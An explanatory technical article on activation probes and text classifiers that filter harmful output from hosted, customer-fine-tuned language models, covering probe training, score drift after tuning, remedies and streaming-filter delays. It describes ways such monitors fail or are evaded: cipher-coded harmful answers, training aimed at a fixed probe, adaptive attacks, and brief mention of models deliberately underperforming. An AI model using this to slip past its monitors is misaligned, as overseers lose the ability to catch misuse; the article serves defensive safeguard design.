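Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that can store the data in the customer's cloud account. It sends alerts to the customer's staff, who can read the conversations and may already have clearance to handle them. This should work well when an employee misuses the model or someone steals the company's credentials, but if the customer has trained the model for misuse, the alerts go to the people responsible for it.

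## How activation probes reuse the served model's computation

Input, output and exchange classifiers and monitors that store conversations all work from text. A provider that runs a model also has the numbers the model computes while processing that text. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to judge whether a conversation is harmful.

Researchers at Anthropic, Google and elsewhere have mostly tested probes on models whose weights did not change after the probe was trained. A customer's fine-tuning changes those weights, so the results apply better to probes on base models than to probes on fine-tuned ones.

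### What activations are

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called activations, and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer's list determines which token the model is likely to write next. Anthropic describes activations as normally "used, then discarded".

The activations for a token also depend on the text before it. If an answer begins "Mix two parts of the first", the activations at "first" can differ between a conversation about bread dough and one about something dangerous. A probe therefore gets some of this context from the served model, while an exchange classifier has to process the conversation to work it out.

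A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W \cdot h_t + b$$

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function. If there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1, and b were −1, the total z_t would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.82.

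A probe calculates its score from activations that the served model has already computed. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier calculated its scores in the same way, but from the activations of a separate model that the provider also had to run. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

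### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built the probe in Anthropic's final system. They needed a score at every token, as Sharma and colleagues had for the output classifier, but their labels covered whole exchanges, so they changed the usual training method in two ways.

The first was to average the probe's totals over the latest M tokens before converting them into a score:

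$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Without averaging across tokens, one misleading token could get a whole answer blocked. Suppose the name of a chemical in a safety leaflet gives a total of 8, and the 15 tokens before it give −2 each. The name alone would score 0.9997, but the average over the 16 tokens is −1.375, which gives a score of 0.20. A passage of real instructions should produce high totals at many tokens in a row, so it would still score highly.

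Once the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window. It combines each new total with the previous average, so the provider stores one number instead of the last 16 totals.

The other change gives some tokens more weight in the training loss. Suppose two training conversations open with the same question about how pesticides work, but only one goes on to ask for a nerve agent. The label for the dangerous conversation is 1 from its first token, and the label for the harmless one is 0. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead used

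$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where y is the label, T is the number of tokens and BCE is the same binary cross-entropy as before. A token with a high averaged total gets far more weight than one with a low total. If the opening has an average of −4 and the request for a nerve agent has an average of 4, each token in the request counts about 3,000 times as much. The probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no cost.

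In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises false alarms. It puts most of the weight on a confident mistake at one point, which is appropriate because a single flag is enough to stop the answer.

### How well the probe works alone

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the smaller text classifier in their two-stage cascade and almost as few as with the larger one, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

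In the researchers' ablations, which removed or changed one part of the design at a time, each change to training made the probe more robust on its own, and both together made it more robust still. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows made the probe worse. The new method also worked better than the running-maximum loss that Sharma and colleagues had used for the 2025 output classifier. Using activations from every layer worked better than using any smaller selection the researchers tried.

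The 1.4% figure probably makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if harmful text had already reached the user. The red-teamers also had no chance to adapt to the probe, because they had attacked other filters. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is a drawback for customers such as hospitals and pesticide makers.

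### Retraining the model's last layer

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with a more powerful way of reusing the model's computation. They retrained a copy of the model's last layer to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The copy takes its input from the served model's earlier layers, so it adds only one layer's worth of computation and doesn't affect the model's answers.

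The researchers trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test included red-teaming prompts and prompts disguised in new ways. The researchers measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, since a filter with a higher rate would be of little use in a real service.

| Method | What it uses | Illustrative extra computing | Comparable separate classifier |
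|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | The average activations over the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than one 0.6% of the model's size |
| Moving-average probe | The highest moving average of the token scores | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% of its size |
| Suffix probe | The activations after an added question about whether the prompt is harmful | 3% | Between 2% and 9% of its size |
| One retrained layer | The activations entering the last layer | 4.25% | About 25% of its size |

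The percentages are relative to the served model. Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential, so the computing figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least computation are only illustrative. The separate classifiers might have done better with more training.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one, which suggests that the earlier layers already compute most of what the classifier needs. The partly retrained models did worse than fully trained ones on data like their training data, even when they did equally well on unfamiliar attacks. A provider that chose its classifier by the usual validation test could therefore reject one that detects new attacks well.

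### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Two classifiers are more useful together when they make different mistakes. Suppose each classifier's score contains a random error with variance v, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ. The error in their average then has variance

$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging cuts the variance by only 5% if the error correlation ρ is 0.9, but by 25% if ρ is 0.5. Two text classifiers trained on the same data are likely to make many of the same errors. A probe uses different information, so its errors should overlap less with a text classifier's.

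The results of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest gain.

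The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly too good. However, equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so the choice probably made little difference. Anthropic's final system uses

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −2 (invented figures), the combined total is 0.75. The text classifier's negative score lowers the total considerably, but the total stays positive.

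To save computation, the system calculates this total only after the probe flags an exchange, so the cascade cannot catch anything the probe misses.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even without averaging scores. They think the low-compute first stage screened out harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged. They warn that this advantage could disappear against attackers who find a reliable way past the first stage.

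### When inputs are much longer than the training examples

Google researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Some test prompts had a harmful request placed before, after or among the files of large code repositories. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

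Averaging over the whole prompt fails because the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. Suppose each of an attack's 100 tokens has a total of 4, and every other token has a total of −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1 and the score is 0.27.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens to weight more heavily, but in a long enough prompt, the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens would have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 1% in the long one.

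Kramár and colleagues therefore tried taking the highest score instead of an average. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights, and adds up each head's highest value across the prompt. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but the more harmless tokens a prompt contains, the more likely it is that one of them will produce a misleadingly high value.

The design they selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. For one head, with attention weights α_j and token values v_j, this is

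$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The short window stops distant text from diluting an attack, and the averaging reduces false alarms from single tokens. The table compares the main designs with Gemini models that the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
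|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
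| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points. The choice of design affected the error far more than the starting point did. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design cut the median error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of the 100 versions typically cut it by only 0.3 percentage points.

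An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs. It reached an error of 2.53%, statistically no different from the selected probe's. The search also independently produced designs that take a maximum.

### Whether Google's probes match text classifiers

In the main results from Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models. The ranking depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted relative to missed attacks. In the main results, flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counts 10 times as much as missing an attack. When the researchers raised this weight to 50 and reset the probes' thresholds, the selected probe design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32%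 for Flash.

The weighted error also hides large weaknesses. In the main results, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. Of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. On a set of known jailbreaks, however, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

These differences suggest that the probe and the language model could work well together, and Google's cascade combines them differently from Anthropic's. Google's probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower measured error than either the probe or Flash alone, at a small fraction of Flash's cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

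Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covers only users' inputs and cyber misuse, so it doesn't test whether a probe can stop an answer partway through. It also compares probes with models that were only given instructions, whereas Anthropic compared its probes with models it had trained as classifiers.

There is little evidence for Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations, though it is plausible for some attacks. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that a probe might be less robust under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Anthropic's final system did well in red-teaming, but that tested the probe and text classifier together. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly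 reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Small numerical differences between servers

Even with fixed weights, a model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The order can affect the sum because the chip rounds intermediate results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

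In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether such differences change a probe's decisions. He trained 768 probes on three models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights, then varied the batch size and number format. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of decisions changed. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, which are much more precise, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 decisions.

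Probe decisions were less stable once the model had started writing its answer. By the 20th token, 2.8% of them differed between runs, mostly because the answers had changed. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25% of answers. Probe decisions changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of cases where it hadn't.

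Overall accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token, because new mistakes and corrections largely cancelled out. A provider that monitored only accuracy could miss that many customers would get a different decision on another run.

This could matter when a customer disputes a blocked answer. If the provider sends the original request again, the model may write a different answer, which the probe may let through. A fairer check would run the model over the saved text of the blocked answer. Providers can also use software that gives the same results at every batch size.

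Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, which are easier tasks than spotting weapons instructions, and his batches of 4 to 16 requests were small for a commercial service. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their decisions are less clear-cut. But his probes used the activations at a single token. Averaging over 16 tokens, as Anthropic does, should reduce the effect of rounding errors, though it wouldn't help when the text itself changes.

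### Training a probe from a few examples

When a provider discovers a new kind of misuse, it may have only a handful of real examples but plenty of harmless traffic. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes under similar conditions on two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers from a model.

Probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) did better with many negative examples than with an equal number. On spam, training with 1,750 harmless emails raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045, and their recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra harmless emails made almost no difference to AUC and slightly reduced recall on spam text messages, which the training data did not include.

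Adding spam written by a language model improved the probes up to a point. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing it 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's writing style. A provider that found three examples of a new attack could therefore generate a few more, but shouldn't expect hundreds of variations to make a good training set.

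Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples, although the trend wasn't perfectly consistent. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model could classify correctly. A probe for a new technical hazard might need many more examples, particularly if the served model's activations don't clearly distinguish dangerous work from routine work.

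## What fine-tuning does to an activation probe

An activation probe is only partly independent of the customer. The customer's fine-tuning changes the activations the probe takes as input, so the same text can get a different score even though the probe stays the same.

Suppose harmful text gets an average total of 2.0 from a probe on the base model, with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter flags any total above 0. If the totals follow a normal distribution, recall is

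$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{s}\right)$$

where μ is the average total, s is the standard deviation, τ is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On the base model, recall is Φ(2), or about 98%. If tuning lowers the average to 0.5, recall falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The filter now misses 31% of harmful text instead of 2%, although nobody has touched the probe or its threshold.

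### Shifted scores and lost separation

A linear probe's total is a weighted sum of activations, so if tuning changes the activations by Δh, the total changes by W · Δh. For example, if a probe has two weights, 2 and −1, and tuning raises the first activation by 1 and the second by 2, the total stays the same, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. If tuning instead lowers the first activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, the total falls by 2. A small change in the activations can therefore disable a probe that a larger change in a different direction could leave unaffected.

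What happens to harmless text matters too. Suppose harmless text has an average total of −2.33 on the base model, also with a standard deviation of 1, so that the filter wrongly flags 1% of it. The table shows two ways that tuning could produce the same loss of recall:

| Case | Average total, harmful text | Average total, harmless text | Recall | False positive rate | AUC | Recall after re-setting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text |
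|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.0 | −2.33 | 98% | 1% | 0.999 | 98% |
| All totals fall by 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.83 | 69% | 0.006% | 0.999 | 98% |
| Only harmful totals fall | 0.5 | −2.33 | 69% | 1% | 0.977 | 69% |

In the second row, the probe separates harmful from harmless text as well as it did before fine-tuning, and moving the threshold to −1.5 restores the old performance. In the third row, the scores of the two groups are closer together, so no threshold restores the old performance and the provider would have to retrain the probe.

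AUC is of little use as a warning in either case. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't change in the second row and falls by only about 0.02 in the third.

### How far probes drift in practice

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA for general instructions, safety or privacy and applied the probes unchanged. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, adapter and layer. In about 14%, it fell below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable. Storing the base model's weights at lower precision, which providers do to save memory, caused a drop of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases and never made a probe unusable.

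The probes for harmful requests typically lost 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. That figure includes the low-precision models, so the typical loss from tuning alone was probably larger. In a smaller check, probes on the models' answers lost more AUC (0.082) than probes on prompts (0.030). This counts against using a probe as an output filter.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much smaller losses. He trained probes on four base models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, then applied them to the developers' chat versions and to reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

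The probes kept working even though the models' activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. In a simple geometric model, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups after a rotation of θ, so it would keep 87% after 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output, like the change in the two-weight example that left the total unchanged.

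However, the probes' default threshold didn't carry over as well to the reasoning models. It flagged 38% to 68% of a set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on one model, then measured what it flagged on the model's successor. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

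Thresholds became too low in one case and too high in another. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and recall rose from about 40% to 79%. Between the first and second instruction-tuned versions, the false positive rate fell by about 94%, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Checking only AUC would not have revealed either problem.

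Most of these comparisons used developers' own releases, which usually involve far more training than a customer's adapter. But Shire and Kim also tuned Mistral-7B with small adapters, and found that training on safety data changed the false positive rate more than the same amount of general training on Alpaca. Duan's probes for harmful requests also degraded mainly after safety tuning and hardly at all after privacy tuning. Drift may be worst for customers whose work is close to the probe's subject, such as a company that tunes a model to moderate violent posts. This isn't a firm rule, because the most stable of Duan's four probes, which distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, was also close to the subject of safety tuning.

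It's not clear why AUC fell so much more in Duan's tests than in the other two studies. One possible reason is that his probes used the activations at a single token, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and Shire and Kim over many more. Layer choice seems a less likely explanation, because Shire and Kim tried every second layer in their first group of models and found serious drops in AUC in only 2 of 156 cases. If averaging helps, Anthropic's 16-token average should make its probes less prone to drift than Duan's. But the studies also used different models and training data, so we can't tell from them whether averaging made the difference.

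### Training aimed at the probe

All this drift came from training that wasn't designed to affect the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training that targets a fixed probe can stop the probe from flagging harmful behaviour the model still shows, although a newly trained probe can detect that behaviour again.

Such training would be harder for a hosting customer than it was for the researchers, who could calculate how each change in the weights would affect the probe's score. A customer supplies only example conversations and receives neither activations nor scores. A provider can preserve much of this difficulty by keeping the probe's scores private.

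### Three kinds of remedy

A provider can adjust the probe for each tuned model, train one probe on many tuned models, or run the probe on an untouched copy of the base model:

| Remedy | Work for each new tuned model | Extra computing per request | Does tuning affect the activations used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Run stored harmless text through the model | Almost none | Yes |
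| Retrain the probe | Run labelled harmful and harmless text through the model | Almost none | Yes |
| Train one probe on many tuned models | Only testing | Almost none | Yes |
| Use an untouched copy of the base model | None | Up to about as much as the served model uses | No |

### Adjusting the probe for each customer

Re-setting the threshold is the simplest remedy. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the provider could run 1,000 harmless prompts through the tuned model and set the threshold so that ten of them score above it. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, re-setting the threshold brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no harmful examples or new labels, so a provider could apply it automatically after every training job.

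The same prompts can show how far a model has drifted. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten exceed the threshold, so counting them gives a noisy answer. Shire and Kim instead use the average and standard deviation of all the scores, before tuning (μ₀ and s₀) and after it (μ₁ and s₁), to estimate how much the false positive rate has changed:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((\tau-\mu_1)/s_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\tau-\mu_0)/s_0\big)}$$

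If tuning moved the harmless average in the earlier example from −2.33 to −1.8 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, G would be about 5, meaning about five times as many false alarms. In the first group of models, this check caught 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A check based on AUC caught only 2% of those cases. A provider that already has the scores might as well reset the threshold after every fine-tuning and use G to pick out models that need a closer look.

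The stored prompts also have to resemble the customer's traffic. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which re-setting a threshold restored the false positive rate only when the harmless text came from the same population as the text originally used to test it. A hospital's questions may score higher than ordinary ones, so a threshold set on ordinary chat could block too many of them. The provider could use examples from the hospital's training file instead, but that would let a dishonest customer influence the threshold.

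If tuning has brought harmful and harmless scores closer together, the provider has to retrain the probe. This requires running labelled examples through the tuned model, but the provider can use the same ones for every customer. With 4,000 examples of 500 tokens each (invented figures), each tuned model would need to process two million tokens once. In a check of 42 cases, Duan found that retraining typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The tuned models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of text, but along a somewhat different direction.

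*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also supports using adapter-specific tools. It reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model, which break activations down into more interpretable features, may miss part of what an adapter adds. This is indirect evidence for probes, which perform a much narrower task.

Retraining still depends on having suitable examples. A provider's stored examples are unlikely to contain the pesticide maker's private compound names or a disguise that a customer has taught the model. They also contain other models' answers, while the filter will have to judge answers in the tuned model's style. The provider could label the tuned model's answers to a set of test requests, but this would take more work than reusing old examples.

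A third adjustment keeps the original probe and converts the tuned model's activations into a form that suits it. The provider runs the same unlabelled text through both models, then fits a matrix A that maps the tuned activations h′ back to the base model's. The probe's total becomes

$$z = W \cdot (A h') + b$$

Duan tested this in 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. His standard was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. The probes for harmful requests did much better, returning to about their original AUC.

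A provider that uses this method should also re-set the threshold. Duan concluded that none of these probes needed any further adjustment of their scores, but this doesn't hold for a fixed threshold. When Shire and Kim applied one version of the method to nine adapters, the false positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 for all nine. With a stricter version, which allows little more than rotating the activations, the rate was off by that much for three of the nine.

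### One probe trained on many tuned models

Adjusting a probe for each customer works best when the provider has examples of the kind of text the tuned model handles. A customer's private cipher is the hardest case. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests whether a probe trained on several tuned models can detect harmful content in ciphers it wasn't trained on.

Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark, CIFR, that covers both legitimate and dishonest customers. Its harmless fine-tuned models answer general questions, work on proteins or imitate a stronger model's answers, and the benchmark tests each on questions that suit its purpose. Its harmful models answer dangerous requests in the seven codes described earlier. The benchmark keeps some models, codes and prompts out of the training data to measure performance on new cases.

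The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each dataset. They then trained a single linear probe on activations from eight of these models, four harmless and four harmful, using the last token's activations at layer 32. Most of the middle layers worked about equally well. The table gives the share of correct decisions, which for the coded tests is the same as recall because all the coded messages were harmful:

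| Test | Used in training? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmless datasets | Yes, with different prompts | 100% |
| Three harmless datasets | No | 99.6–100% |
| Four codes | Yes, with different prompts | 100% |
| A code that looks encoded, similar to two in training | No | 96.8% |
| A prose code, similar to one in training | No | 99.3% |
| A different type of code | No | 99.5% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of more than 99%, which is true of every test but one. The probe's clearest advantage was on the two codes that read as ordinary prose. It caught 100% of one and 99.3% of the other, far more than the Claude monitor caught from the text alone. The tuned model has learned the code, so its activations can contain information that an outside reader doesn't have.

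A probe trained only on plain language was poor at detecting harmful messages in new codes. Adding one type of code to the training data greatly improved detection, and each further type helped a little more. A provider could get similar variety by tuning its own models on a wide range of codes, languages and specialist subjects, without waiting for a customer to misuse the service.

The results may overstate how well the probe recognises harm, because the harmful and harmless training examples came from different sets of models. The probe could have done well by detecting how each model had been trained, or by detecting coded text. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a real danger. Its probe for models that deliberately underperform also flagged 99.0% of examples from one harmless adapter and 99.5% from another.

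The best test would be to send harmless coded messages to the harmful models. Youstra and colleagues left this out because they didn't define what legitimate use of a harmful model would be. Their benchmark includes plainly worded harmful requests for the harmless models, but they don't report the probe's results on these separately.

This uncertainty matters more if the probe blocks answers than if it only helps a provider decide which tuned models to investigate. Detecting suspicious training would help with that decision, but a blocking probe that reacts to unusual training or coded text could block the retailer's complaint codes or the clinic's shorthand.

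Youstra and colleagues also looked for other directions in the activations that predict harm. They trained a probe, removed the information it had used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions separated the test examples almost perfectly, and some signal remained until around the 300th. If these directions represent harm, a provider whose probe has drifted should have many others to use. But differences between the two sets of models could also explain why so many directions separate the examples.

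Other customers' models may also differ more from the training set than the test models did. All the models in the study had the same base and used much the same adapter settings. The researchers also didn't test the probe against customers who adapt to it. A hosting provider can limit the settings customers choose, but would have to train a new probe for each base model it offers.

### Running the probe on an untouched copy

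Instead of adapting the probe to the tuned model, the provider can run the conversation through the base model and apply the original probe to those activations. The tuned model writes the answer, and the base model only processes the text. The probe's score is then

$$z = W \cdot h_{\text{base}}(x, y) + b$$

for a request x and an answer y. Nothing in this formula depends on the customer's training except the text itself, so the probe becomes a fully separate filter. Harmless tuning can no longer make it drift, and training aimed at the tuned model's activations has no effect on the copy's. The provider can also use one probe and one threshold for every customer with the same base model, though customers in technical fields might still need a different threshold.

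A provider that keeps LoRA adapters separate from the base weights W already has the original model in memory. The provider can process the text once with W + BA to serve the customer and again with W alone to run the probe.

The second pass removes most of the computational advantage that made probes attractive. If the probe reads activations from every layer, the copy has to do about as much arithmetic per token as the served model. For a probe at layer 32 of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the provider could stop the copy at that layer and do about 40% as much arithmetic.

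The provider could use the computing needed for a full copy of the model to run a large text classifier instead. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, the best probes only matched separate classifiers less than a tenth of the served model's size. If that holds here, a full copy would need far more computing than a separate classifier that gave the same protection. Retraining the copy's last layer would help, but a dedicated classifier that performed as well would still need much less computing.

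Running the copy on only 5% of traffic would add at most about 5% to the provider's computing. A probe on the tuned model could choose most of that traffic, but some should be chosen at random in case the probe has drifted.

The copy also lacks what the customer taught the tuned model. It has had no special training on the pesticide maker's compound names, and a harmful answer disguised as a dinner order may produce much the same activations as a real dinner order. No one seems to have published a test of a probe on an untouched copy. The nearest evidence is the Claude monitor's weakness on prose codes, but Claude is a different model and judged the text by following instructions, so a probe might do better or worse.

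A provider could also run both probes on the same sample. If their scores differ on ordinary harmless text, the tuned model's probe has probably drifted and needs a new threshold or retraining. If the scores agree on ordinary text but the tuned model's probe flags a strange answer that the copy's probe passes, the tuned model may have learned a meaning that the base model lacks. The provider should then compare the answer with the customer's training file.

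## Latency, computing cost and wrongly blocked requests

Running a probe on an untouched copy of the base model can nearly double the computation for each request. Most filters need far less, but they can also make users wait, and all of them block some harmless requests. Reducing one of these problems often worsens another or weakens the protection. For example, a provider can avoid the wait by releasing text before the filter has checked it, but some harmful text will then reach the user.

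### When to release the text

A provider can hold an answer until the filter has checked all of it, release it in checked chunks, or release it immediately and withdraw it later if necessary. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, estimated the delays for a guard model with 4 billion weights that takes 36 milliseconds per check. They replayed stored answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten tokens each. If the served model writes 80 tokens a second, their figures imply these times, not counting the time it takes to process the prompt:

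| Method | First text appears | Last text appears | Can the user get unchecked text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 2.04 s | 2.04 s | No |
| Pause the model after each chunk for a check | 0.16 s | 2.58 s | No |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.16 s | 2.04 s | No |
| Release at once and check afterwards | 0.01 s | 2.00 s | Yes |

Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds only 36 milliseconds in total, because the model takes 125 milliseconds to write a chunk and the filter finishes well before that. The advantage shrinks as the served model gets faster. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the filter falls slightly further behind with each chunk and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

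Many tuned models write short answers or run when no user is waiting. If a model processes documents overnight, the service can hold every answer until the filter has checked it. But the retailer's model, which replies with a code such as "B7", might write its answer in 40 milliseconds, so a 36-millisecond check would nearly double the response time. Checking in chunks wouldn't shorten the delay, because the whole answer fits in one chunk.

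### Microsoft's two streaming modes

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for filtering streamed output from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, the application gets each token immediately, and the filter checks it afterward. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

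A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, enough for a short set of instructions. In Microsoft's example, a request for song lyrics, the application has already received the flagged text, which runs from character 65 to character 1,056. Microsoft recommends that applications remove such text from the screen. It suggests the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools.

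Any customer can choose the asynchronous mode when configuring a filter. The insurer could write software to remove flagged text, but a dishonest customer could set up its own application to keep that text. The risk is also greater for a tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests, because a base model's first 1,000 characters would usually be a refusal.

Some developers may choose the asynchronous mode only because the default looks slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, describes text arriving slowly "in big chunks" and reports users' suggestion to switch to the Asynchronous Filter. It also suggests a function that smooths how the text appears without changing the filter. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails similarly offers synchronous and asynchronous modes and buffers text by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior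 to filter content* (2026).

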